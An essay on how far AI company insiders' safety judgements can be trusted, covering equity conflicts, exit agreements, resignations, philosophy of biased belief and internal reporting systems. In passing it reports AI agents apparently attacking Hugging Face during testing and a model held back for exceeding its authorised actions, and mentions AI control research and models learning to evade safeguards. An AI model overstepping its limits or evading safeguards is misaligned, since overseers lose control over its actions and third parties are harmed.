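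Carlsmith expected that a company might be an echo chamber and that people absorb the views around them. As precautions, he had already published his main views on AI, and he planned to stay in touch with people who held a variety of other views. The lawsuit experiments somewhat support the first precaution, since litigants were less biased when they made their estimates before learning their roles. But Carlsmith would not rule out learning things that brought him closer to his colleagues' views, because he saw no strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions.

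That refusal is reasonable, because such a promise would oblige him to ignore good inside information. But it also means that if he comes to agree with his colleagues, outsiders won't know whether he learned something or was merely influenced. The size of the change may help them judge. Carlsmith put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits. If his figure was 20 per cent, a later fall to 18 would be about what one would expect from the role alone, based on the debating experiment. A fall to 5 per cent would be about twelve times as large in log-odds, and he should be able to say what evidence caused it. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how much years in a job add to an effect measured over an hour or two.

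He also agreed in advance that Anthropic would have to approve his public writing about his work there. He could write freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself, though he would keep the communications staff informally updated. He recognised that informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time could still make him say less, and he said he would treat being unable to write as he wished as a strong reason to leave.

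Carlsmith showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. In it, he says that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He could say this as a new recruit, which is evidence against the idea that AI companies silence everyone who thinks they are dangerous. But he was a well-known writer who spent a fair amount of time settling the terms before he joined, and an ordinary engineer may not think to do that or have the standing to insist.

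Carlsmith was not confident that he had chosen correctly. He thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but was less sure of this than he would like. He also worried that too many people concerned about safety already worked there, which could lead to groupthink or make them less willing to criticise the company. His frankness about the dangers of AI doesn't show that he is right about his employer.

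### The dispute over equity

One reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic. The reader thought that anyone whose job involves evaluating Claude should first make sure they won't lose a fortune if they conclude that it is unsafe to train or release.

Another Anthropic employee replied that owning shares hardly affected their own decisions. They could not remember ever thinking about the value of their shares when they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. A reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The E-Settle experiment supports that reply, because the agents who valued E-Settle badly underestimated the effect of their role. But it also gives the employee some support, because agents on a flat fee were biased too.

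The employee admitted to other biases, such as friendships at work, a secure and prestigious job and the appeal of inside knowledge, and thought that equity added only a tiny amount. Some people take this as a reason not to worry about shares, but one reader concluded that staff should refuse them and also plan how to deal with their colleagues' influence. Larger biases from other sources don't make the bias from equity any harder to remove.

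Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real. He distinguished two problems with equity. It could bias his judgement, and even if his judgement was sound, it could give him a reason to want something other than what was best for the world. He noted that a salary can have similar effects, since an employee may keep quiet to protect it. He planned to accept the shares for now, if he stayed long enough to receive them, and to keep considering whether to give them up. His reasons included the good that donations could do, and his own freedom, security and family. He intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value.

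Employees who plan to give the money away still have the conflict, and it may be larger. According to one of Carlsmith's future colleagues, Anthropic matches the donations of relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their equity. Suppose an early employee owns $1 million in shares and pledges half of them, and the match also moves with the share price. Charities then stand to receive $2 million and she keeps $500,000. If the price falls by 10 per cent, she loses $50,000 and the charities lose $200,000. If she cares about the charities as much as about herself, the fall matters two and a half times as much to her as it would without the pledge and the match. She may also feel less need to guard against this motive because it is generous.

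The participants also disagreed about credibility. One thought a shareholder might be more persuasive inside the company, because she could tell her colleagues that a delay would cost her money too. Many people outside the company assume that staff warn of extinction because such warnings are good for business, so they would find an employee with no shares easier to believe.

Carlsmith saw difficulties in asking only safety staff to give up equity. Equity makes up a large part of their pay, and if they received nothing in its place, some good researchers would choose other work. Paying them the same amount in cash would avoid that problem, but the company's leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence, would still have the largest conflict of interest.

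### Are outsiders asking for the wrong things?

Rohin Shah leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that outsiders often press AI companies for the wrong things. He was speaking for himself, not for Google. He thinks catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue dangerous goals of their own, is plausible enough to justify spending his career on it, but he has seen no argument that makes him expect it by default.

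Shah objects to the firm commitments that critics often ask companies to make, because the best policy keeps changing. Two or three years before the interview, he said, many safety researchers wanted to add more writing about alignment to the text that models learn from, so that the models could help with the research. Opinion had since largely reversed, partly because a model might learn from such writing how to evade the safeguards. A company that had committed to the first policy would now be stuck with it. He also thought that commitments don't work, because a company can escape one if it wants to, and he cited the successive versions of Anthropic's safety policy as an example. After the interview, Anthropic published a third version that mostly dropped the word "commitment".

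Critics also want companies to test each model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Shah said this rewards fast tests, because companies want to launch quickly. Since he expects abilities to grow fairly smoothly, he would rather test at intervals and set the limits low enough to leave a safety margin. He made an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, which can change a lot from one version to the next.

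Both arguments would leave Google with more freedom, so an outsider might suspect them, but Shah gave reasons that outsiders can check, such as the change of opinion about which texts models should learn from. He also asked for outside auditors with enough access to study Google's practices in detail, which would leave it with less freedom. He wanted them partly because they would not have the biases of people inside companies. His confidence that Google is more trustworthy about its promises than Anthropic or OpenAI deserves more caution. He gave a reason, that Google is very reluctant to promise anything, but Van den Steen's theory would also predict such confidence in somebody who chose to work there.

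Shah gave another reason why companies fail to act on criticism. A model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed and competence in many languages, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another. He therefore advises outsiders to think of a company as apathetic rather than hostile, and to explain exactly what it should do and why this won't harm anything else. On this account, staff may agree with a criticism and still not act on it for a year, because they can make only a few safety changes at a time. Outsiders could easily mistake the lack of response for defensiveness.

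He told interviewer Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that the most useful outside research for his team had been Redwood Research's work on AI control, which studies how to safely use a model that may be working against its users. Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its systems, but Redwood supplied a way to compare safeguards and a distinction between trusted and untrusted models. This is one clear case of insiders learning from outsiders, though Redwood was helping them do something they already wanted to do.

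Google DeepMind also used to survey its researchers about safety and ask what had changed their minds. 80,000 Hours reports that, as Shah recalled, all but one of the answers named an improvement in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. This fits Gao's remark that people inside trust what they see more than arguments. Good criticism may have had little effect on them, though people often forget the arguments that prepared them to take an event seriously. Seeing what a model can do is good evidence, but anybody could get it by using GPT-4, so in this case working at the company gave researchers no great advantage.

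Even if Shah's judgement is excellent, his team can only advise Google. If he objects to a launch, he tells his manager, who can recommend against it, but Google's chief executive can overrule them both. Shah thinks this arrangement is healthier than giving his team a veto. It also means that the quality of a company's safety staff gives outsiders only indirect evidence about the quality of its decisions.

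### What former employees could not say

*OpenAI Exodus* lists seven safety researchers who left OpenAI within about six months in 2024. One of them, William Saunders, announced in a public post that he had resigned in February. When someone asked him why, he answered "no comment".

In May of that year the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to agree never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreements also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and emailed former employees to release them from the agreements. Piper later said she was quite confident that OpenAI had released people widely, though the overwhelming majority did not immediately comment in public.

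The episode shows how badly outsiders can misread silence. Suppose half of the people who leave a company have a serious criticism of it, and 60 per cent of those would say so if they were free to. Out of 100 people, 30 would speak. The 70 who stayed silent would include 20 with a criticism, so a silent former employee would have a 29 per cent chance of having one. But if an agreement stops all 100 from speaking, the chance stays at 50 per cent. An outsider who didn't know about the agreement would wrongly find the silence reassuring.

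Anthropic had used similar terms. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he knew of Anthropic agreements that barred people from criticising the company or disclosing the ban. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had recognised that its routine use of such terms conflicted with its mission and had recently been removing them. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear on this point. Habryka answered that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade this. Neel Nanda confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden it, and said that Anthropic had since released him from the agreement.

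Companies in many industries ask for these terms when they pay people to leave, and a lawyer may have copied them from a standard contract, so they may not have been meant to hide danger. That would not explain why companies whose founders often spoke about their responsibility to the public kept them. According to a critic who relied partly on unnamed sources, an Anthropic employee tried to have the clause removed and failed.

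Both companies changed their terms after outsiders exposed those terms, so they can respond to criticism when it is public and plainly correct. If McCandlish's account is accurate, Anthropic had begun making changes before Habryka wrote. But dropping a clause is a small concession, so it is weak evidence about how a company would respond to a critic who wanted it to delay a model for six months.

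### What current employees choose not to say

Exit agreements can't explain why current employees stay silent. In an online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind described a milder pressure on them. As he understood it, large companies let only employees they trust not to produce a damaging headline talk to journalists or appear on podcasts. The company may also ask for the right to edit a podcast. An employee who repeatedly said alarming things would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might risk their job only if they continued after being told to stop.

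In his own interviews, the researcher said only things he believed and avoided some subjects altogether. He regretted that listeners might draw mistaken conclusions about his views, but thought his influence inside the company justified that risk. He advised people to assume that anyone who represents a large company in public isn't fully speaking their mind.

A critic in the discussion objected that companies cite their alignment research to justify building dangerous systems, so a researcher who discusses that work cheerfully but can't add that the whole race is reckless may help mislead the public. The critic thought the researcher should raise the matter inside the company and, if it refused to change, resign and say why. The researcher replied that the press office's rules show little about the rest of a large company, because different departments want different things and senior people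 rarely have time to notice. He may be right, but the rules still probably make employees sound calmer in interviews than they are.

More pressure from staff would not always make a company safer, because the staff can be wrong. One outside safety researcher thinks it has sometimes been good that employees did not push Anthropic's leaders very hard. For example, many people in AI safety objected to the company building the most advanced models, and he thinks much of their reasoning was mistaken. He also thinks the leaders had been either dishonest or careless about whether they would build them. When employees stay silent, outsiders always lose evidence, but whether the company's decisions get worse depends on what the employees would have said.

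### Who noticed the attack first?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that it had been attacked a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), which it had been testing. The attack had been public for four days before OpenAI made this connection.

This case is relevant to what employees believe and what information reaches them, but not to whether they stay silent, since they can't conceal what they don't know. An OpenAI employee who said on 17 July that the company had caused no serious incident that month could have been sincere. Defenders of insiders assume that staff hear about accidents and near misses before anyone else, but here the staff apparently did not.

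The delay also has innocent explanations. The victim of a break-in usually notices it first, and tracing the culprit takes time, so four days may have been quick. Hugging Face could see the damage and OpenAI had the records of what its agents had been doing, so each company had part of the evidence, like the teams in the earlier example.

The incident also differs from cases in which a subordinate hesitates to tell the boss. At NASA, engineers knew about the damaged O-rings, but the news did not reach their superiors. When AI agents act on their own, there may be no human witness, so even a company full of candid employees could miss what happened. Encouraging people to speak up would not help with that, and someone would have to monitor the agents.

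One insider, Shah, had pointed to this risk seven months earlier, arguing that a misaligned model could do more harm inside a company, where it has many permissions, than after its release to the public. Critics who concentrated on tests before release were paying less attention to that risk. Shah's remark supports the claim that knowing how the work is done helps people judge where the danger lies, but he worked for a different company, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's staff expected trouble.

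### A letter and a shelved release

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That is hard to reconcile with the view that insiders are either unworried or too frightened to speak. Signing together also makes speaking easier, because an employee who fears that her colleagues will label her a troublemaker has less reason to worry if hundreds of them have signed too.

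The number is weaker evidence of what employees in general believe. If the companies employed 11,000 people in total, for example, 1,100 signatures would be a tenth of the staff, which is compatible with Gao's impression that most of his colleagues don't take the extreme risks seriously. And someone who sincerely wants the whole industry to slow down may still underestimate the risk her own employer creates.

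People who did not sign also did not necessarily disagree. Carlsmith had not signed an earlier public statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. He favoured the right kind of global ban, but wanted to think more about what sort of public support a safe technology should need. Counting signatures alone would group him with people who see no danger.

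Two months later OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The results reached people who could stop the launch, and they stopped it. If everyone at OpenAI had been so inclined to see the model as safe that no test could worry them, the company would have released it.

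But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. After the attack on Hugging Face, a second public incident could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits or new laws. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. The decision is therefore stronger evidence that the company responds to risks to itself than that it responds to risks that would fall only on other people. Outsiders also can't tell how often a bad test result changes a decision, because they have no list of the launches that went ahead despite worrying results.

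### How to read a resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he gave up equity that had not yet vested, which makes it very likely that he meant what he said. His departure also slightly lowered the average level of worry among Anthropic's staff. This illustrates the problem with surveying only the people who remain.

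Coxon's resignation doesn't show whether he had seen anything alarming inside. People can join already believing the risk is high, as Carlsmith did when he put it in double digits before his first day. Coxon may have learned something that raised his estimate, which would be evidence about Anthropic's models or its conduct. Or he may have held the same view all along and changed his mind about whether working there helped, in which case his resignation might only show that he was disappointed in his own influence. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what he believed when he joined and what changed.

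People often assume they know why someone left an AI company, sometimes wrongly. One person who left OpenAI wrote that he had wanted better security there but had not resigned because of it. If that had been his reason, he said, he would first have tried harder to find out what security measures the company had, and would have raised specific objections. Outsiders who took his resignation as a protest against poor security would have been wrong about his motive and would have credited him with an investigation he never made. Gao says that most of the people worried about extinction who left OpenAI did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy.

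A cluster of resignations looks more telling, but how much it shows depends on how many people could have resigned. Suppose that 15 per cent of a company's safety researchers leave in an ordinary year, independently of one another. Seven or more departures within six months would happen by chance about one time in 13 in a team of 50, and about one time in 500 in a team of 25. The seven departures named in *OpenAI Exodus* are therefore much stronger evidence of something unusual if they came from a small team. Even then, they could have had a single cause. Colleagues who resign together may all have seen the same danger, or they may have followed a leader they admired, and only what they say afterwards can help an outsider tell which.

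## Should an insider's judgement be discounted?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company puts the chance of a serious accident there at 3 per cent. An outsider learns that she applied because she admired the company, owns a million dollars of its shares and eats lunch every day with people who agree with her. None of this is evidence about the company's safety tests, and she may be right about the 3 per cent. It is not obvious that these facts should change the outsider's own estimate.

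### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, mocked a common version in a 1941 essay and named it Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that he never needs to refute anybody, since he can assume his opponent is wrong and explain the error.

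Lewis thought this got things in the wrong order. If a man works through his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank, a friend who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum, because studying the man's character won't show whether it is right. The man's wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake.

An estimate of an unusual risk is harder to check than a sum. An engineer can show how many tests a product failed, and a critic can check that number. But she must also judge whether the tests resemble real use and how likely it is that everyone has overlooked something. Her listeners can't redo those judgements themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust her. Knowing how she came to her belief may help them decide.

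Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. The philosopher Roger White opens *You just believe that because* (2010) with an example. He believes that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, and that memory also justifies the belief. By contrast, the engineer's shares could make her think the company is safe without giving her any reason to think so. Many influences on an insider both give her evidence and sway her in other ways. Three years of working beside the safety team would teach her how good its work is, and would also make her fond of its members.

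### Evidence about one's own thinking

Facts about how a person reached a belief can be higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable her thinking is rather than about the question itself. The philosopher Katia Vavova defends the importance of such evidence in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), where she imagines learning that someone had hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine. The hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital, but learning of it should make her less sure.

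The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He held that people with good reasons for a belief can count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. An employee could likewise say that she was lucky to join a careful company and to learn from its culture how to recognise care.

Vavova tests this reply with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The researchers then tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that pushed them towards this conclusion, and that all of those participants were convinced. They won't say which video you saw. It would be absurd to reply that you must have been lucky enough to see the video without the cues, because pet therapy does work.

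Being convinced makes it more likely that you saw the hidden cues. Suppose there were 100 people in each group, the hidden cues convinced everyone who saw them, and the data alone convinced half of those who saw the ordinary video. Of the 150 convinced people, 100 had seen the hidden cues, so a convinced participant has a two in three chance of having seen them. If you had been 90 per cent sure, and would have been 50 per cent sure without any data, your confidence should fall to about 63 per cent.

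The researcher who ran the experiment could also be under some hidden influence, as anybody could. But she has no reason to think so, while you, the participant, have good evidence that you probably are. Vavova thinks the origin of a belief should worry someone when it makes error probable, not merely possible. If an employee knows that her company hired mostly people who already thought it safe, she is more like the participant than the researcher.

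### Cohen's choice of university

The best-known real example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the analytic-synthetic distinction, while Harvard graduates tended to reject it. Analytic statements are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried". The truth of synthetic statements, such as "all bachelors are untidy", also depends on how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, but it disturbed him that he apparently did so because he had gone to Oxford.

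According to Vavova, White argued that such discoveries matter only because they reveal something else, usually disagreement. In White's view, Cohen should be troubled that intelligent people who know the same arguments disagree with him. White also considered a version in which Harvard had no graduate students, but Cohen had good reason to think that any it did have would reject the distinction. White granted that this should trouble Cohen too, but thought the worry was still about disagreement.

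Vavova replies that people can have reason to doubt a belief that nobody disputes. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole country, the lack of dissent would not reassure anyone who found out. For her, the question is whether Cohen has good reason to think his belief is mistaken, and disagreement is only one way to get such a reason.

White's and Vavova's accounts lead to the same advice in most companies, because insiders usually have a critic who disagrees with them. The advice could differ for a project that no outsider knows about. On White's account, an employee should ask whether capable outsiders would disagree with her if they knew about it. On Vavova's, she should worry even if they would all agree with her, as long as she has reason to think they share her bias.

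Cohen's position is much like that of two friends who start with the same opinions and join rival AI companies in different cities because of where their partners live. Five years later, each believes her own company is the safer one. When they joined, neither expected one company to teach her to judge safety better than the other would. At least one of them is mistaken, and neither has a reason, apart from her opinion of the companies, to think the mistake is her friend's. By Vavova's reasoning, both should become less confident.

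But such a discovery doesn't always require a change of mind. Vavova imagines that students tend to adopt the views of charismatic teachers, and that Harvard's W. V. Quine was very charismatic while Oxford's A. J. Ayer was a bore. Cohen could then reasonably suspect that Harvard had influenced its students more. One of the two friends might likewise know that her rival's staff receive most of their pay in shares, while she receives only a salary. That would be a fair reason to trust her own view more, because it doesn't depend on her belief that her company is safer.

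### Christensen's independence principle

A principle associated with David Christensen, another philosopher, covers both cases. When someone decides how seriously to take a person who disagrees with her, she should not rely on the reasoning behind her own view. Vavova extends this to any evidence of error, arguing that people should adjust their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence for it.

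If two accountants add up the same column and get different totals, neither can settle the matter by saying that their own total is right and the other's must therefore be wrong. But one can point out that she used a calculator and checked twice, while her colleague did it once in his head. That would be a good reason to trust her, and it doesn't depend on which total is correct.

The principle is a problem for the way insiders usually answer doubts. When a critic suggests that belonging to the company has distorted an engineer's judgement, she may reply that she has watched the safety team for years and that its work is excellent. But the critic is questioning her ability to judge that team. She may also say that she would have noticed if something were wrong, or that she would have resigned, but both replies depend on the same judgement. Feeling unbiased is not enough either, since the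 agents who valued E-Settle were much more biased than they felt.

She may have better answers, such as a record of forecasts on questions since settled, or notes on the company's risks that she wrote before she applied. She may also have assessed a rival by the same method and found it safer than her own company. Any of these would count in her favour even if her current estimate of the risk were wrong.

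The principle applies while she is assessing how reliable she is, and afterwards she can go back to what she has seen and use it as evidence. Even during that assessment, she can take into account that she has read 200 test reports that the critic has not, because that is true whatever the reports contained. But she can't yet use the fact that they were reassuring.

### Kelly and other critics of independence

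Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that a person who has weighed the evidence correctly need not change her mind just because someone equally able disagrees. Vavova notes that he later moderated this position. In his revised view, disagreement is evidence that people must weigh together with the original evidence.

His worry is easiest to see with two engineers, Ana and Ben, who read the same file, which supports a risk of 10 per cent. Ana reads it correctly, but Ben mistakenly concludes 3 per cent. If both set their own reasoning aside and meet halfway in log-odds, they end up at about 5.5 per cent, and Ana has given up the right answer for a wrong one. If Ana had made Ben's mistake too, they would have agreed on 3 per cent and seen no reason to change. In both cases, what the file supports affects the final answer only through two fallible people's readings of it.

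A defender of independence can reply that Ben is just as sure as Ana that he read the file correctly. If Kelly's advice is to stand firm when you are right, both will think it applies to them. If their errors are independent, unbiased and equally large on average, then over many files the average of their two estimates will have half the squared error of either one's own. Both will therefore be more accurate over time if they routinely meet halfway, even though doing so makes Ana less accurate in this case.

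Kelly's objection is more persuasive when the reasoning can be shown to others. Before they split the difference, Ana should take Ben through the file, because he may find his mistake. Lewis's advice about the bank balance was the same. The independence principle is most useful when they have compared their working, neither can find an error, and they still disagree.

Other philosophers, called permissivists, think the same evidence can sometimes support more than one reasonable conclusion. Gideon Rosen gives the examples of jurors divided over a difficult case and scientists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. If he is right, an employee and a critic could both be reasonable, and the employee need not be troubled to learn that she would have sided with the critic if she had never joined. Vavova answers that a person can still violate her own standards. An engineer does this if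 she wants two independent tests before she will trust another company's product but only one for her own, even if either standard would be reasonable on its own.

### From 3 per cent to 5.5

Suppose the engineer's 200 colleagues all agree with her figure of 3 per cent, while 20 equally able outsiders put the risk at 10 per cent. If everybody's estimate counts equally, averaging them in log-odds gives 3.4 per cent, only 0.4 percentage points above the insiders' figure.

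But judging by how many colleagues agree with her gives them far too much influence. The weight their agreement deserves depends on how likely they would have been to agree with her if she were wrong. Suppose she began by thinking that the true risk was equally likely to be 3 or 10 per cent, and her colleagues all agree with her estimate of 3 per cent. If the company hires so selectively that the chance of their all agreeing on 3 per cent would be 90 per cent if that were the true risk, and 80 per cent if the true risk were 10 per cent, their agreement should make her only 53 per cent sure that her estimate is right. If the company hired without regard to belief, those chances might be 90 and 10 per cent, and she could then be 90 per cent sure.

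She therefore does better to treat her company's view as one opinion and the outsiders' as another. In log-odds, 3 per cent is −3.48 and 10 per cent is −2.20. Their midpoint, −2.84, is a risk of about 5.5 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 6.5 per cent. Averaging in log-odds gives a lower figure because log-odds measure change by proportion, so going from 3 to 5.5 per cent counts as much as going from 5.5 to 10.

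Equal weight is only a starting point. It treats the outsiders as a single opinion too, which is sensible if they have all read one another's articles. If three groups of outsiders had each reached 10 per cent without contact with one another, she might count them as three opinions against one, which would give 7.5 per cent.

Real inside information, by contrast, is a reason for the insider to stay closer to her own estimate. Suppose she has seen confidential test results that halve the odds of an accident. The outsiders would presumably have said 5.3 per cent if they had seen the results too, and halfway between that and her own 3 per cent is 4.0 per cent. If the results divided the odds by 3.6, they would account for the whole disagreement and she could stay at 3 per cent.

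Correcting for a known bias also changes the result. Suppose that working at a company makes a 10 per cent risk look like 6.5 per cent, roughly the effect a role typically has in laboratory experiments. If she corrects her estimate by the same amount in log-odds, it rises from 3 to 4.7 per cent, and the halfway point rises to 6.9 per cent.

| What she knows | Her new estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing that favours either side | 5.5% |
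| Three groups of outsiders reached 10% independently | 7.5% |
| She has seen tests that halve the odds, and the outsiders have not | 4.0% |
| Insiders' estimates are too low by the amount above | 6.9% |
| She has seen the tests, and insiders' estimates are too low | 5.0% |

All these answers are higher than her original estimate and lower than the outsiders'. The exact figures depend on quantities she can only guess. She also decides for herself that the tests halve the odds, and her bias could affect that judgement as much as it affects her view of the company. She could better justify the lower figure if she had written down, before seeing the test results, how far good results would change her mind.

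### The symmetry problem

C.S. Lewis describes Bulverists as people who try to show that their opponents' beliefs have causes while their own have reasons, in a passage quoted by a reader under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). A critic does this if he attributes the engineer's 3 per cent to her shares and colleagues but his own 30 per cent to the evidence. His own history could also have influenced his estimate, and in the earlier hiring example selection alone produced a gap about this large.

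The insider argument may also appeal to people for personal reasons, such as having been turned down by the company in question. That would be a poor reason to reject the argument, because anyone can examine the experiments that support its premises.

Lewis thought that the origins of opinions could do harm. Mere Inkling's *When the Learnèd Deserve Gentle Ridicule* quotes his explanation of why he helped set up the Socratic Club, a debating society at Oxford. He feared that people who think alike would gather in small circles and hear about their opponents only by rumour, so that each group heard the others' worst arguments rather than their best. This could happen in a company's canteen or on a forum for its critics. His remedy was to bring opponents into the same room, where they could answer for themselves.

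If insiders are biased towards reassurance and outsiders are equally biased towards alarm, the engineer has as much reason to move towards the middle as if neither were biased. Correcting for bias would raise her estimate from 3 per cent to 4.7 and lower the outsiders' from 10 per cent to 6.5, and the halfway point would still be 5.5 per cent. She would have a reason to stay at 3 per cent only if the critics were much less reliable than she is.

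Experiments suggest that taking a side biases people about equally whichever side they take, since the debaters on each side ended up about equally far from the adjudicators. But people differ in how much their careers depend on their views. The engineer could lose her salary and her shares if she concluded that the company should close. A professor who criticises the company in his spare time would lose little by changing his mind, whereas the director of a campaign against it might lose his donors and his job. It makes more sense to consider what each person would lose than to discount every outsider's judgement equally.

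Both sides also work from filtered evidence. The engineer's managers may not pass bad news on to her, so although she has more evidence than the critic, what she has may all be reassuring. The critic sees only what the company publishes, what former staff tell him and what journalists think worth reporting, and the most alarming parts of that are probably the ones that people repeat.

Outsiders do have one advantage, which is that they can be selected without regard to their opinion of the company, for example by choosing researchers at random from a professional directory. Nobody can select insiders this way, because they all decided to join and have so far decided to stay. In the hiring example, the people whose estimates were closest to the truth neither joined the company nor wrote against it. Such people seldom take part in arguments about the company, so an insider who compares her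 judgement only with that of its loudest critics is making too easy a comparison. But they may also know very little about the company, and a well-informed employee would judge it far better than a random sample of uninformed people.

### Does anyone's view survive?

Selection and upbringing have influenced everybody's beliefs about almost everything. If that were enough to disqualify a belief, no one could trust any of their beliefs, including the belief that they shouldn't trust them. White was suspicious of independence principles for this reason. A person who needed independent proof of her reliability before trusting her own judgement could never get it, because she would have to use that judgement to assess the proof. He concluded that people must sometimes be entitled to endorse their own reasoning without independent proof.

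Vavova avoids this result by requiring people to revise their judgements only when they have good independent reason to think they are unreliable. They don't first have to prove that they are reliable. Evidence that a company hires only optimists, or that its managers block bad news, would give its staff such a reason. The mere possibility that the company has misled them is not enough, just as the mere possibility that we are brains in vats is no reason to doubt that we are drinking coffee.

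Vavova's principle implies, oddly, that people whose beliefs all rest on the one in doubt don't have to revise it. In her example, everything Cohen believed depended on the analytic-synthetic distinction, so if he set it aside, he would have nothing left with which to assess his reliability. The same exemption would give an employee whose beliefs all depended on her employer less reason for doubt than a colleague who had worked elsewhere. Hardly any employee is that dependent on one company. Even someone who joined at 21 and learned everything about AI safety from her employer can assess her position using things it didn't teach her, such as how confident the staff of other companies were before their accidents.

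Many insiders' beliefs don't change under this kind of examination. An engineer who says that a valve failed three times in 100 tests can show the records to anyone, and it doesn't matter why she works there. Her opinion that three failures are acceptable is less secure because it depends more on her judgement. But she may only have to move from 3 per cent to 5.5 per cent, which is far from giving up her view or adopting her critics'.

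People who make this adjustment can mislead others if they report only the result. Suppose the engineer adjusts her estimate towards the outsiders' and tells a regulator that the risk is 5.5 per cent, while the outsiders, who have not adjusted theirs, still say 10. If the regulator takes a figure midway between the two, about 7.5 per cent, he counts the outsiders' opinion twice. The engineer should give him both her figures and explain that 3 per cent is her own reading of the evidence and 5.5 per cent is her estimate after allowing for the disagreement.

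## Which arrangements help an organisation hear outside criticism?

An engineer who knows about a danger and keeps quiet needs a safe way to report it. One who underestimates the danger has nothing to report, so the company has to change how she forms her judgement or ask somebody else. If it asks an outsider, that person needs to see what she has seen. Companies in other industries have long tried remedies for each of these problems, and researchers have measured how well some of them work.

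### Why Google's prediction markets faded

In a prediction market, a junior employee can, without telling her own boss anything, move a price that the chief executive sees. Google's markets forecast well, but the first closed in 2011 and the second had trouble influencing decisions. Schwarz, who built the second, explains why in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*.

The first market, Prophit, ran into problems that had little to do with its accuracy. Its creators meant to release it to the public and treated the version inside Google as a trial. Online gambling was mostly illegal in the United States, so they needed a federal regulator to take responsibility for the market, and Google lobbied for this with Microsoft and Yahoo. After the financial crisis, politicians had little interest in loosening the rules for new financial products. The team then struggled to get engineers,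 and most of its members moved on.

Schwarz launched his own market, Gleangen, in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had placed bets on it by late 2022. He offered to improve the forecasts that Google used when buying computers, power and land for its data centres, where a mistake could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers accepted that the market would be more accurate. But Google judged them more on whether other teams could follow and adjust the forecasts, so they had little to gain from more accurate ones.

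He had already met a more direct obstacle at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, where he built a prototype market that forecast his team's safety measures. A vice-president told him that the forecasts would help divisions share safety information, which his own division aimed to restrict. An AI company that keeps its teams apart to protect secrets might well react the same way.

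In 2022, traders on Gleangen, Google's internal prediction market, were betting on the company's progress with language models when ChatGPT's success surprised its executives. Staff close to Google's own models were much less surprised. Schwarz, who ran the market, concluded that he had asked the wrong questions, since executives would have cared more about what OpenAI and Microsoft were going to do. Forecasts about competitors also don't embarrass any managers, but a company that wants to judge its own risks needs answers to questions that do.

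A prediction market could also help an organisation take outside criticism seriously. If a critic claims that a safety test misses a certain fault, the company could let staff bet on whether testers will find that fault within six months. Staff would gain by working out whether the claim is right, whatever they think of the critic. This works only for claims that somebody can settle fairly soon.

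### Anonymous reports and legal protection

Many companies pay an outside firm to run a telephone line or website where staff can report problems anonymously. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million such reports from about a thousand American public companies. When use of the system was one standard deviation higher, a company had about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements. A rise in reports therefore does not necessarily mean that conduct is getting worse.

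The reports themselves may not have prevented the lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid being sued. Staff also tend to use these lines to report misconduct such as harassment or theft, and seldom to raise doubts about whether a safety test is good enough. Anonymity gives weak protection when few people know the information. If only three employees have seen a test result, their manager can easily guess who reported it.

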